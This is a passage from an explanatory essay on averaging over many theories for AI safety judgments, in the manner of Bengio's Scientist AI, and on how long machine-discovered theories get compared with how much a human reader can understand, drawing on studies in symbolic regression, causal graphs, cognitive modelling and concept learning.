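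Bengio and colleagues favor averaging over theories because ordinary training often leads a network to assign all its probability to an arbitrary one of several explanations that fit the data equally well. They extend the argument to instructions. A safety rule written in words has several plausible readings, and a system that averages over them can reject an action that is dangerous under only some of them.

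The protection is weaker for dangers that take longer to describe. If the enzyme theory fitted the data as well as its rival but took ten more bits to describe, its posterior probability would be about 0.1 percent instead of 4 percent, and the reported risk would fall to about 0.2 percent.

### A million one-page theories

Suppose the data leave twenty questions about the drug open, each with two plausible answers, and any combination of answers is possible. Each combination is a separate theory, so there are 2^20, or 1,048,576, theories. Many of them differ from one another in a single line, but at one page each they would fill more than a million pages, so a person could read and understand any one theory but not the whole collection.

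Counting theories overstates the problem when most of them are very improbable. A better measure is the effective number of theories, which is 2^H, where H is the entropy of the posterior in bits:

H = −Σ_T P(T given D) × log2 P(T given D)

If N theories are equally probable, the effective number is N. If one theory has all the probability, it is 1. For the twenty questions, treated as independent, it depends strongly on how far the data favour one answer to each:

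| Probability of the leading answer to each question | Effective number of theories | Probability of the single best theory |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,048,576 | about one in a million |
| 90% | 666 | 12% |
| 99% | 3 | 82% |

In the middle row, each question's leading answer is 90 percent certain, but someone who knew all of those answers would have only a 12 percent chance of holding the right theory.

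Ignoring the less probable theories can be unsafe even when the effective number is small. If one theory has 99 percent of the posterior and a thousand others share the last 1 percent equally, the effective number is only 1.13, but the only theories that predict a rare disaster could be among the thousand.

### When data shrink the mixture

If one theory predicts better than its rival by an average of 0.01 bit per observation, every 1,000 observations multiply the odds in its favor by about 1,000. If the data separated the two answers to each of the twenty questions at this rate, 1,000 observations would cut the effective number of theories from over a million to about 1.2. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2025) explain in *Bayesian symbolic regression* that when the true equation is among the candidates, its probability approaches one as the data grow, under any prior that didn't rule it out.

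The long run may be far off, since at 0.0001 bit per observation the same odds take 100,000 observations, and noise makes the differences smaller. Fajardo-Fontiveros, Reichardt and colleagues (2022) measured the effect of noise in *Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data* by adding random errors to data from a known equation. At each noise level they generated 40 datasets of 100 points and checked whether any other equation was more probable than the true one. With little noise, none was. As the noise rose, another equation became more probable on some datasets and then on virtually all of them. Beyond that point, no method could have identified the true equation from the data alone. They estimate that with four times as much data, the true equation can be identified at roughly twice the noise.

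With even more noise, most of the surviving equations were trivial, such as "the answer is always the same number". So a posterior can favour very short, readable theories because the data contain too little information to support longer ones.

Between these extremes, many equations fit about equally well, and Roger Guimerà and Marta Sales-Pardo think this is the usual situation with real data. Some of the evidence comes from the Bayesian machine scientist, a program they and colleagues described in *A Bayesian machine scientist* (2020). The program starts from a simple equation and repeatedly proposes a random change, such as replacing a plus sign with a multiplication sign. It accepts or rejects each change depending on how it affects the total description length. Over a long run, each equation appears in proportion to its posterior probability, so averaging the predictions of the sampled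 equations approximates the posterior predictive distribution. The prior favours equations that use each mathematical operation about as often as people do in their formulas, which should make the individual equations look familiar.

The researchers tried the program on Johann Nikuradse's 1930s measurements of friction in rough pipes. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo cite that work as one example of data that many equations describe about equally well. Each equation is an ordinary formula, but no one could interpret an average over a great many of them.

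### Theories that observation cannot separate

Some theories make the same predictions about everything people have observed, so more data of the same kind will never distinguish them. If two proteins rise and fall together, a graph with an arrow from the first to the second can fit the measurements just as well as a graph with the arrow reversed. The two graphs differ only in what they predict will happen if somebody blocks one of the proteins.

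*Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks* (Deleu, Góis and colleagues, 2022) presents a sampler for causal graphs, where such alternatives multiply quickly as variables are added. The sampler starts from a graph with no arrows. A neural network adds one arrow at a time, never closing a loop, and decides when to stop. Training pushes the probability of ending at a given graph towards that graph's posterior probability. With five variables there are 29,281 possible graphs, few enough for Deleu and colleagues to compute the exact posterior, and the sampler's probabilities for individual arrows matched it closely. They could not compute the exact posterior for larger graphs, since eleven variables already allow about 3 × 10^22 graphs.

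Deleu and colleagues then applied the sampler to 853 measurements of eleven proteins in human immune cells. The posterior remained spread over multiple graphs, including some that observation could in principle tell apart. The sampled graphs were also barely better than chance at identifying the arrows in a reference graph that biologists had inferred, though that graph may itself be incomplete. Scores improved when they used a larger dataset that included experiments in which biologists had disturbed particular proteins. Experiments can therefore narrow the range of graphs that observation leaves open.

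*Joint Bayesian Inference of Graphical Structure and Parameters* (2023) presents a later sampler that draws both the graph and the numbers that describe how strongly each variable depends on its causes. Its output is closer to a complete theory, but there is more to read.

### When every theory is wrong

The mixture can also shrink when it shouldn't. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) distinguishes problems where one of the candidate theories is true from problems where all of them may be wrong, and places most scientific discovery in the second group.

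Suppose a coin is fair, but the only two theories are that it lands heads 30 percent of the time and that it lands heads 70 percent of the time. They are equally wrong. In 1,000 tosses, 515 heads and 485 tails would be an ordinary result, but it would put the 70 percent theory ahead by about 37 bits, or odds of around 100 billion to 1. The effective number of theories would be 1, and the predicted chance of heads on the next toss would be about 70 percent instead of 50. A nearly equal blend of the two theories would have predicted well.

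Stacking, which chooses the blend of theories that best predicts held-out data, gives this result. The blend can be harder for readers to interpret, because stacking can keep several theories in use permanently, with weights that no longer express how likely each theory is to be true. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* recommends stacking for prediction and a separate search for compact laws to test. It also recommends checking whether the data look like anything the favoured theory would produce. In the coin example, that check would expose the error at once, since a coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time almost never gives as few as 515 heads in 1,000 tosses.

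### Ways to shorten the list

The simplest remedy is to report the single best theory, and researchers with a whole posterior often do this. *Integral Bayesian symbolic regression for optimal discovery of governing equations* (2025), which extends the machine scientist to scarce and noisy data, samples many equations to find the most probable one. *VaSST* (2026) used the machine scientist as a benchmark and kept only the equation with the shortest description from each run.

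Using only the best theory often reduces average accuracy very little. In Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues' tests, the best equation predicted new data about as well as the noise allowed, except with few data points or at intermediate noise levels. But a theory can be accurate on average and still miss rare harms. In the drug example, the best theory is nearly right 96 percent of the time, but it leaves out the enzyme. Adding error bars to its fitted numbers wouldn't fix that omission. *Are you sure?* (2026), a survey of uncertainty in equation discovery, covers both methods that fix an equation's structure and estimate only its parameters, and methods that treat the equation itself as uncertain. Only the second kind could include the enzyme.

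A second option is to group similar theories and describe one from each group. The 29,281 graphs on five variables fall into 8,782 groups whose members can't be distinguished by observation alone, so this grouping shortens the list only about threefold. It also hides the disagreements that matter most to someone deciding whether to act, because graphs in the same group can make opposite predictions about an intervention. With a sample of equations, one could instead pick an equation whose predictions lie near the middle of the sample. This gives the reader a real formula but doesn't show what the outlying ones predict.

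Listing the uncertainties separately works much better when they are independent. Twenty questions with a probability for each answer fit on half a page, and if the questions are independent, a reader can multiply these probabilities to get the probability of any of the million theories. Deleu and colleagues summarised their posteriors this way, giving one probability for each possible arrow. Five variables allow twenty arrows, so twenty numbers summarise 29,281 graphs.

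However, those arrows are not independent. If the data show that one of two proteins drives the other, but not which one, each direction has a probability of 50 percent. A reader who multiplied the two numbers would conclude that there is a 25 percent chance of both arrows, which the rules don't allow, and a 25 percent chance of neither, which the data rule out. Similarly, if a danger needs two conditions and each has a probability of 10 percent, the chance of both could be anything from zero to 10 percent, and a reader can't tell which from the list. Adding a probability for every pair of questions would help, but twenty questions would need 190 more entries, and some dangers depend on three or more conditions.

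### What all the good theories share

Another approach is to report only what holds in every theory that fits well. Machine-learning researchers call the set of all theories that fit well a Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give contradictory accounts of the same crime. The statistician Leo Breiman borrowed the name for the finding that many different models often fit the same data equally well. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) recounts an early case from credit scoring. Bruce Hoadley, who designed scoring models at Fair Isaac, found that all his models with 27 to 36 characteristics performed the same on the test data.

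Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, compute these sets for small decision trees. They score a tree by its number of errors plus a penalty for each endpoint, and the Rashomon set contains every tree whose score is within a chosen margin, such as 3 percent, of the best. On a dataset about customers who cancel a service, their program took 35 seconds, while the exact method from *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) took nearly 35 hours. On two datasets, the new program found more than a million trees better than the best one from an earlier approximate method. Users are meant to search the set for a tree with some further property, such as fairness or agreement with known causes, rather than read every tree.

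Having many good theories can help readability, since one of them may be simple. *Falling Trees* (2026) cites proofs that simple models can compete with complex ones on noisy tabular data. If a credit decision needs only one usable model, the most readable one may work as well as any of the others.

For oversight, it is more relevant to find what the whole set has in common. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) describes a measure called model class reliance, which gives the range of a variable's importance across all the good models. If the lowest value is high, every good model depends on that variable, and a reader can rely on this finding without choosing a model. If the range starts at zero, at least one good model does not depend on it.

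The shared findings omit any danger that only some of the theories predict, which is the kind averaging was supposed to catch. In the drug example, the theories share no finding about the enzyme. Reporting the whole range of predicted risks, from 0.1 to 90 percent, would include the danger, but it would not show that only 4 percent of the posterior supports the high figure. Also, with a total description length of 3,000 bits, a 3 percent margin would admit theories 90 bits longer than the best, which are 2^90 times less probable. A set that wide is likely to contain an exception to almost any general statement.

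### One theory made of hundreds of programs

Not every system with many small parts averages over rival theories. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, had a language model write hundreds of short Python programs that together predict what happens next in a video game. One program might encode that a player who touches a skull dies, and another that pressing left on a platform moves the player left at a certain speed. The system multiplies their predictions:

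P(next state) ∝ P_1^θ1 × P_2^θ2 × P_3^θ3 × …

Each P_i is the probability of the next state according to one program, and each weight θ_i reflects how much that program helped explain the recorded play. The system deletes programs with very low weights. A program that makes no prediction about a feature treats all of that feature's values as equally likely, so it leaves the product unchanged.

The programs in this product all apply at once, unlike the theories in a mixture, which are alternatives. Together, the programs form one long theory, which ran to more than 4,000 lines for the game *Montezuma's Revenge*. WorldCoder, an earlier system that writes a single program, produced fewer than 100 lines for the same game. Its theory was easier to read because it left out how platforms and ladders work, but it allowed the player to fly around the map. When both systems used their theories to plan,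 the long one led to the game's first reward and the short one never did.

A reader can check one of the hundreds of programs in a minute. Predicting what the whole system will do is harder because, where several programs apply, the result depends on how their weights combine. Multiplying probabilities can also give a warning much less influence than averaging them does. If one part assigns harm a probability of 90 percent and another assigns it 0.1 percent, an equal average gives 45 percent, while their product, with both weights set to 1, gives 0.9 percent. Multiplication suits parts that each encode a different fact about the world, but it would defeat the purpose of averaging if the parts were competing theories of whether an action is safe.

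### A network in place of the list

All of these remedies start from a list or sample of theories, but the inference machine in the Scientist AI design doesn't work through such a list when it answers a question. Nobody can compute the full sum over theories, so Bengio and colleagues would train the network to estimate its result directly. The individual terms are not stored anywhere in a form a person could read.

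The 2025 version keeps a separate network that generates theories, so people could still draw some and read them, but they would often miss rare ones. For example, a theory with 1 percent of the posterior probability has a 37 percent chance of not appearing in 100 independent draws. In the later plan Bengio presented in November 2025, the network estimates the probability of a statement directly, so there may be no complete theories to draw.

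The single number also doesn't show where the risk comes from. The drug's 3.7 percent risk came from a small chance that a theory predicting very high risk is true, so a laboratory test of the enzyme could nearly settle whether the drug is dangerous. The output would be identical if every theory predicted liver damage in 3.7 percent of patients, but then the test would change nothing, and the company would need to find out which patients are vulnerable.

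The network's estimate may also be wrong. For the protein experiments, other researchers had computed the exact posterior probability of each arrow, though not of whole graphs. Deleu and colleagues compared these probabilities with their sampler's on pairs of arrows, one in the reference graph and one not, by measuring how often the arrow in the graph got the higher probability. It did about 82 percent of the time with the exact calculation and 70 percent with the sampler, while guessing would give 50 percent. They could measure this loss because the problem had only eleven variables.

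## How large machine-found theories turn out in practice

Most systems that search for theories give the user one theory or a short list instead of averaging over thousands. Researchers have started to measure how long these theories are and whether anybody can follow them.

### Equations

Symbolic regression is the search for an equation that fits a set of measurements. Ordinary curve fitting starts from a fixed formula, such as a straight line, and adjusts only its numbers. A symbolic regression program, such as the Bayesian machine scientist, also has to find the formula, which it builds from operations like addition, multiplication and logarithms. Many of these programs imitate evolution by keeping a population of formulas, changing them at random and favouring the ones that fit best.

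A longer formula can usually fit the data better, so some programs return a set of equations of different lengths, called the Pareto front, instead of a single equation. The set excludes any equation if another is at least as short and at least as accurate, and better in one of the two. The user then decides how much extra length a gain in accuracy justifies.

Kahlmeyer, Voigt and colleagues (2026), in *ERBench*, illustrate the choice with Newton's law of cooling:

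T(t) = T_room + (T_start − T_room) × e^(−kt)

Suppose a cup of tea at 90 °C stands in a room at 20 °C, with k = 0.05 per minute, and somebody records its exact temperature for 30 minutes. The best-fitting equations of five kinds compare as follows:

| Equation | Fitted numbers | Typical error, first 30 minutes | Prediction for 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 15.4 °C | 56 °C |
| Straight line | 2 | 2.9 °C | −22 °C |
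| Quadratic | 3 | 0.36 °C | 61 °C |
| Cubic | 4 | 0.03 °C | 1 °C |
| Newton's law | 3 | 0 | 23 °C |

After an hour the tea is really at 23 °C. If the search could use only powers of t, the curve would include longer and longer polynomials, each more accurate over the first half hour but none reliable for long afterwards. Once the search can use exponentials, Newton's law replaces the quadratic and the cubic on the curve, and making the equation longer can't improve it. The data alone might not show which equation is right, since the cubic and the true law differ too little during the first 30 minutes to be distinguished with a thermometer accurate to a tenth of a degree.

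Long equations are also much harder to find. With four operations and three symbols, there are 36 possible formulas with one operation, about 31 million with five and about 3 × 10^15 with ten, counting equivalent formulas separately. Kahlmeyer and colleagues report that every known method recovers the true equation less often as equations become more complex. The short formulas that symbolic regression produces are weak evidence that the world is simple, because these programs would seldom find a long law if there were one.

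Even short laws are still hard for machines to find. Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues (2025), in *Call for Action*, ran 25 methods 30 times each on 24 datasets, and no method was best on all of them. Half of the datasets came from physics and astronomy, and some were tiny. Kepler's has six rows, too few to justify a long equation even if the true law is long. Aldeia and colleagues also cite a test by Thing and Koksbang of 12 methods on 28 problems from cosmology and particle astrophysics, in which most methods did poorly. Language models may have memorised famous equations, so Kahlmeyer and colleagues keep their test equations secret.

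### Programs that predict choices

When an animal learns from rewards, its next choice depends on memories that nobody can observe directly. A theory of its behaviour has to specify what the animal remembers, how each reward changes those memories, and how they lead to a choice. Psychologists usually write such theories as short programs.

In *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) had a language model write programs that predict the choices humans and animals make. They adapted FunSearch, a system in which the model proposes new versions of a program, a computer scores each version, and the model then revises the best ones. For all three species they studied, the resulting programs predicted choices better than the best hand-made models. But *Automated Discovery of Interpretable Cognitive Programs underlying Reward-guided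 behavior* (Castro Rivadeneira, Stachenfeld and colleagues, 2025), a related study of rats, found that a simple neural network predicted choices even better than the programs did, so the programs missed some predictable pattern in the rats' behavior.

A year later, many of the same researchers closed most of that gap and measured how much complexity this added. In *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*, Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues (2026) used five datasets on people, monkeys, rats and fruit flies. In the human experiment, people repeatedly pressed one of four keys and received between 1 and 100 points. The researchers measured fit as the average probability that a program gave to subjects' actual choices, using only subjects whose data had not been used in the search.

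The system first searched for programs that maximised fit, regardless of complexity. The best programs matched neural networks on average. They beat the hand-made models by margins ranging from about half a percentage point for monkeys to 5.8 points for people.

To measure complexity, Kasenberg and colleagues used Halstead effort, an old software-engineering estimate of how hard a program is for a programmer to understand:

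effort = volume × difficulty

volume = N × log2(n)

difficulty = (n1 / 2) × (N2 / n2)

Here N is the total number of symbols in the program and n is the number of different symbols. The different symbols consist of n1 operators, such as + and =, and n2 quantities, such as variables. N2 is the total number of times quantities appear.

A standard learning rule is v = v + a × (r − v), which moves the expected value v of an option part of the way towards the latest reward r. It has ten symbols, eight of them distinct, counting the pair of brackets as one. Its volume is 10 × 3 = 30, its difficulty is 5/2 × 5/3 ≈ 4.2, and its effort is 125. The rule v = r, which replaces the old value with the latest reward, has an effort of about 2.4.

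Effort grows faster than length. Writing the same code twice doubles its volume and difficulty, which quadruples the effort. The best-fitting programs had 12.7 times the effort of the hand-made models but only 2.7 times as many lines. Although these programs had comments and sensible variable names, Kasenberg and colleagues found them repetitive and overwhelmingly long.

The system then simplified these programs in separate runs. Each run had to keep a fixed share of the improvement in fit over the hand-made model:

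| Program | Improvement it had to keep | Effort, relative to the best-fitting program | Could the researchers understand it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-fitting | all | 100% | Not readily |
| High floor | 90% | 30% | Often not fully |
| Medium floor | 75% | 14% | Yes, with moderate effort |
| Low floor | 50% | 10% | Yes, readily |

The low-floor programs averaged 59 percent of the effort of the hand-made models. Of the 58 programs in the study, 54 predicted significantly better than the hand-made model for the same data. So the hand-made models were not on the trade-off curve, and a machine could improve on both their effort and their predictions.

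Reading the short programs also led to discoveries. The program for people seemed to use the standard learning rule, but automatic tests showed that setting the chosen option's value to the latest reward (v = r) worked as well. The values of unchosen options drifted towards the recent average reward. These two rules imply that the latest reward makes people repeat a choice, while earlier rewards make them switch. Kasenberg and colleagues looked for this pattern in the data and found it.

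The table doesn't show how much of the programs' original complexity was needed to fit human and animal behaviour. Some of it was redundant code, but the researchers never ran a search for simpler programs that kept all of the original accuracy. The high-floor programs are better evidence that some of the complexity was needed. They had to keep 90 percent of the improvement, and above that floor the search rewarded only simplicity, yet the researchers often couldn't fully understand them.

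Some search procedures limit a theory's length from the start. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied people's mistakes on ARC, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few coloured grids. A language model changed a few lines of a correct program until the program's output matched a person's wrong answer. This worked for 49 percent of the non-trivial wrong attempts. On the puzzles with human-written solutions, the altered programs were on average 19 percent shorter than the correct ones. When the target was the correct answer, the same procedure shortened programs by only 5 percent.

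The difference suggests that people often simplify the true rule. But the procedure only replaced lines and deleted code that no longer had any effect, so a program could never get longer. The procedure could therefore have missed people who used a rule more complicated than the true one. Half of the mistakes remain unexplained.

### AI models and scientists on the same task

Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building*, asked 25 AI models, 13 senior social scientists and 60 doctoral students to predict which of 13 features, such as a paper's discipline or the share of women among its authors, best indicate whether the paper discusses racial or gender inequality. Each contributor chose five single features and three pairs, gave a direction for each, wrote an explanation, and drew a causal diagram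 for the single features. Li and colleagues compared these choices with the strongest patterns in tens of thousands of papers.

The AI models wrote more elaborate theories. For racial inequality, the averages before anybody saw the results were:

| | Human scientists | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Causal paths in the diagram | 5.2 | 6.6 |
| Hidden variables, which nobody measured directly | 2.2 | 5.2 |
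| Words in the explanation | 126 | 273 |

A score of 1 meant that every choice and direction matched the data, and random guessing would average 0. On single features, the AI models and the humans scored about the same for racial inequality (0.42 and 0.41), and the models scored slightly higher than the humans for gender inequality (0.62 and 0.58). On pairs of features, the models scored 0.40 for racial inequality and the humans scored 0.13, while both scored close to 0 for gender inequality.

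The models succeeded on racial-inequality pairs, but their extra complexity may not be the reason. Models with more elaborate theories predicted no better than the other models, and the same was true among the humans. Li and colleagues conclude that the complexity was partly ornamental.

The test wasn't well suited to finding a benefit, though. Contributors drew no diagrams for pairs of features, the one task where the models had a large lead, so it's unknown whether more causal paths or hidden variables helped there. Word counts were available for that task, and across all the tasks longer explanations didn't go with better predictions. Everyone also had to submit the same number of predictions, so an elaborate theory had few chances to correctly predict something that a simple one left out.

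A language model that rated the theories without being told who wrote them gave higher ratings to those with more causal paths, and its ratings agreed closely with those of two senior academics who rated a sample. Developers who trained theory-writing systems on such ratings would reward complexity whether or not it improved predictions. The models' theories also grew when the models were given the results, from 6.6 causal paths to 8.3 for racial inequality, while the human theories stayed about the same size.

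### Experiments that physicists struggled to explain

The physicist Mario Krenn and his colleagues have used computers to design experiments since the 2010s. An experimental design isn't a theory, but a physicist needs to know why a design works to adapt it. Krenn's first program, Melvin, combined lasers, beam splitters and other optical parts at random and calculated the quantum state each arrangement would produce. It found arrangements for states the team had failed to produce on paper. One arrangement puzzled Krenn until he recognised in it a technique from the early 1990s, which his group then generalised.

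In *Digital Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2025), Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari applied a similar approach to detectors like LIGO, which measure tiny stretches of space with laser light. Their search started from a large simulated grid of mirrors, lasers and beam splitters and adjusted hundreds of settings to minimise the detector's noise. It produced dozens of designs that should outperform the best human plans under the same practical limits. Many early results looked disordered, and the physicists had to clean them up before studying them. They have explained some but not all of the tricks in these designs.

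The search scored only performance, so nothing in it favored a tidy layout. Krenn and his colleagues used a different objective in Theseus, which they presented in 2021. Theseus represents an optical experiment as a network of points and lines and keeps deleting lines as long as the experiment still works. The remaining network is small enough for a physicist to look for the idea behind it.

In *Meta-Designing Quantum Experiments with Language Models* (2024), by Sören Arlt, Krenn and colleagues, a language model writes a Python program instead of a single experimental design. The program takes a number of particles and returns a design for an experiment of that size. To work for every size, it has to contain the rule the designs share, whereas separate designs could be long lists of unrelated settings. A reader can see in the program's loops how the experiment changes as particles are added.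 The model found general designs for some families of quantum states that had no known general design, though it didn't succeed with every family the researchers tried.

### Subjects where people's own models are huge

Human scientists have also written theories that no single person can fully understand. Leading climate models have hundreds of thousands of lines of code, and some have more than a million. They divide the atmosphere and oceans into cells and calculate how air, water and heat move between them. They use separate, approximate rules for clouds and other processes smaller than a cell.

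The philosophers Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg argued in 2010 that nobody can analyse a global climate model part by part. Its modules for the atmosphere, ocean, ice and land affect one another at every time step, and modellers adjust their approximate rules until the whole model agrees with observations. An error in the cloud rules may then compensate for one in the ocean module, so a more accurate ocean module can make the overall results worse. Modellers also can't tell from a wrong result which module caused it. Decades of earlier choices remain in the code because later parts depend on them.

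The climate scientist Isaac Held proposed a partial remedy in a 2005 essay on the gap between simulation and understanding. He recommended that researchers study a hierarchy of models, from very simple to fully detailed, and work out how each level relates to the next. They can then explain the main features of the climate without understanding the largest model in full, but its regional forecasts remain just as hard to trace to their causes.

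In 2012 Jonathan Karr, Markus Covert and colleagues published a model of every known gene function in *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a bacterium with only 525 genes. The model has 28 submodels for processes such as copying DNA and making proteins. Each runs on its own for one simulated second, and then they all update a shared description of the cell. The model includes more than 1,900 measured parameters and draws on over 900 publications. Most of these parameters reflect how one organism happened to evolve, so there is little reason to expect a short law to replace them.

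Cyc, which Douglas Lenat began in 1984, is an attempt to write down common sense in formal logic. It contains tens of millions of statements, mostly about things that people seldom need to say, such as that a person can't be in two places at once. To keep it manageable, its developers divided it into "microtheories", which have to be consistent internally but not with one another. One can include the statement that Dracula is a vampire, and another the statement that vampires don't exist. A reader can understand almost any single statement in Cyc, but it is harder to predict what conclusions the system will produce from millions of them.

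### Whether size comes from the subject or the method

Every subject has a shortest theory that reaches a given accuracy in a given language. The method a machine uses determines how much longer its theory is than that minimum.

A machine's output can be far longer than the shortest description of its subject. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, which introduced FunSearch, describes a mathematical object made of more than 200,000 vectors that a program of a few lines can generate. A method that searched for the vectors directly would have to output the whole list. Krenn's separate designs and the redundant code in Kasenberg and colleagues' best-fitting programs are milder cases. In all of them, a reader who saw only the long version would overestimate how complicated the subject was.

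A method can also make a theory look shorter than it is. In *Learning to Theorize the World from Observation*, Baek, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a system to explain how one image turns into another through a sequence of operations. A penalty multiplies the error by a fixed factor for every extra step. The sequences are short, but the operations are symbols that the system invents, and their meaning lies in the neural network that carries them out. Counting the steps leaves out the network, which is the larger part of the theory.

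A theory has a minimum length that depends on how much it has to predict, and no choice of method can remove that minimum. The balance between the sunlight Earth absorbs and the heat it radiates takes one line to write, and it gives an average temperature of about −18 °C for an Earth without a greenhouse effect. Nobody has found a comparably short way to forecast a region's rainfall, which depends on the shape of mountains and coastlines. Of the two machine-written theories of *Montezuma's Revenge*, only the much longer one was good enough to plan with.

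Cyc is harder to classify. Its size may partly reflect the decision to have people enter common sense one statement at a time. But language models, which acquire much of the same knowledge by a very different method, need billions of weights. Since both methods produced something huge, it is more likely that the subject itself is large, although neither was designed to find the shortest possible theory.

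Researchers could separate the two causes by making a machine shorten a theory without losing accuracy. The resulting length would be an upper limit on what the subject requires, since a better search might still find something shorter. Nobody has done this for a subject as broad as the climate or a living cell. The successes in making machine-written theories short and readable come from narrow problems, such as how a rat chooses between two ports, so they are weak evidence that theories of much broader subjects would be short too.

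## How much theory a human reader can take in

If a broad subject has no short theory, how well people understand it depends on how long a theory they can learn and use. Researchers have tested this mostly with theories of a few lines, and readers often struggled even with those.

### Shorter rules are easier to learn

In *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (2000), Feldman showed 215 people drawings of amoebas whose nuclei varied in features such as size and shading, each with two possible values. A hidden rule determined which amoebas belonged to a species. Participants studied all the members and non-members for 10 to 20 seconds, then saw the amoebas one at a time and said which ones belonged. The experiment covered 41 types of rule, each with three or four features.

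Feldman measured a rule's length by writing it as briefly as possible with "and", "or" and "not", and counting how often the formula mentioned a feature. Three of the rules for features a, b and c were:

| Rule for membership | Mentions in the shortest formula |
|---|---|
| a is absent | 1 |
| a and b are both present or both absent | 4 |
| An even number of a, b and c are present | 10 |

People made more mistakes as the shortest formula got longer. They also did better when the species was the smaller of the two groups of amoebas. Together, these two factors accounted for about half the variation in the results.

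The last rule in the table needs ten mentions only because the formula can't include the word "even". In 1961, Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins found this rule the hardest of the six types they tested. But their participants had to discover the rule, and anyone who was told "an even number" could sort the amoebas easily. A reader who has the right concept can therefore understand a rule that is long when written in other terms.

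Commenting on Feldman's experiment in *The logic of human learning*, Chater (2000) asked how far the result would extend to other kinds of learning. Fass and Feldman (2002) extended it slightly in *Categorization Under Complexity*, finding that description length also predicted how well people learned categories defined by two dimensions, including very irregular ones. Both experiments used tiny theories, so they are weak evidence about theories with thousands of lines.

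Shortening a text doesn't always make its subject easier to understand. Queloz and Beckmann imagine a stenographer who rewrites Tycho Brahe's planetary records in shorthand. The shorthand version is much shorter, but nobody who reads it learns anything more about the planets. Kepler's laws also shortened the records, but they did it by describing how the planets move.

### Longer rules can be more convincing

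People may reject a rule even if they find it easy to apply. In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019) call a rule more comprehensible if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it, and more plausible if people are more likely to accept it. They showed online workers 158 pairs of machine-learned rules and asked which rule in each pair was more plausible. Each pair had a short rule and a long one, and in most pairs the two fitted the data about equally well. In one pair, the short rule classified a mushroom as edible by its smell alone, while the long rule required broad gills, a smooth stalk above the ring, a single ring and brown spores.

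The workers gave about 1,000 judgments. They tended to prefer the longer rules about mushrooms and about the quality of life in cities, but length made no clear difference for traffic accidents or film ratings.

Some workers may have misread "and" as "or", since "friends and colleagues" can mean people in either group. When the researchers added test questions to screen for this, the preference for longer rules disappeared for rules about cities but remained for rules about mushrooms. In another experiment, they showed workers how often each rule was right and how many cases it covered. One rule about films was right for 52 percent of 995 films, and the longer rule paired with it was right for 53 percent of 55 films. Chance could easily shift a figure based on only 55 films by several points. Across the pairs, workers favoured the rules with higher percentages, but the number of cases had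 no measurable effect on their choices.

Readers' opinions of a theory are a poor guide to how well they can use it. In some earlier studies that Fürnkranz and colleagues review, people answered questions less accurately and more slowly with larger models, but in another, doctors rejected a program's rules because they seemed too short.

### The cognitive window

Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, measured how well people could use a theory. They define a theory's explanatory effect as a difference between two groups:

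effect = accuracy of people who studied the theory − accuracy of people who studied only examples

A theory does harm if people perform a task worse after seeing it than they would have without it. "Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning" (Ai et al., 2021) proposes that a theory helps only inside a "cognitive window", which limits both its size and the effort of applying it.

The size limit treats learning as a search through possible theories. A theory in their system consists of clauses, each of which defines a concept by means of one or more conditions. With m templates for a clause, p available concepts and at most j conditions per clause, the number of possible theories with n clauses is

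m^n × p^((1+j)n)

The limit for a group depends on n, the largest number of clauses that everyone in the group can comprehend. Ai and colleagues predict that a theory will do harm if it comes from a set of possibilities larger than this limit.

The effort limit concerns what a person has to keep in mind while using the theory. Ai and colleagues add up the symbols involved at each step. They predict that the theory won't help if this total is at least as high as the total for working out the answer from the basic rules of the task.

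They tested both predictions with the Island Game, which is equivalent to noughts and crosses. Players take turns claiming nine territories on three islands, and a player wins by holding all of one island or three territories with the same resource. The researchers taught every participant that a "pair" means holding two of the three territories needed for a win while the third is still free. A program had learned how to win in one, two or three moves. Its two-move strategy is to create two pairs while the opponent has none, because the opponent can block only one of them. Its three-move strategy is to create one pair that the opponent has to block, leaving a position where the two-move strategy works.

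Ninety people took part online, and the main analysis covered the 58 whose initial scores were near the average. During training, half of them saw explanations based on the program's strategy, and the others saw only which moves were correct. The explanations made no difference to performance on wins in one move, improved it on wins in two, and made it worse on wins in three.

The window fits this pattern. The one-move strategy is to look for a winning move, so explaining it saves no effort. The three-move strategy, with seven clauses, was too large. The game has four templates, two concepts and at most two conditions, so each clause has 4 × 2^3 = 32 possibilities, or 5 bits. The whole strategy therefore takes 35 bits, which is less than the five-state Turing machine's table takes. Online participants could put about two clauses into words, and a group of students about four, so their limits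 were roughly 10 and 20 bits. Ai and colleagues think people learned only part of the strategy and that this partial knowledge misled them.

The limits are much less certain than the formula suggests. Ai and colleagues estimated the limits from answers given in the same experiment, so the results couldn't test them independently. The main analysis included only nine students and found no significant effect. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses also found no consistent effect. The session was designed to last an hour, so it only shows what people can absorb quickly.

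Language models might make such strategies easier to learn by explaining them in plain English. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) tried this with the strategy of finding a faulty part in an electrical circuit by choosing the test that divides the possible faults most evenly. If any of eight parts could be at fault, a test that separates them into two groups of four gives one bit of information, compared with about 0.54 bits for a test that separates one part from the other seven.

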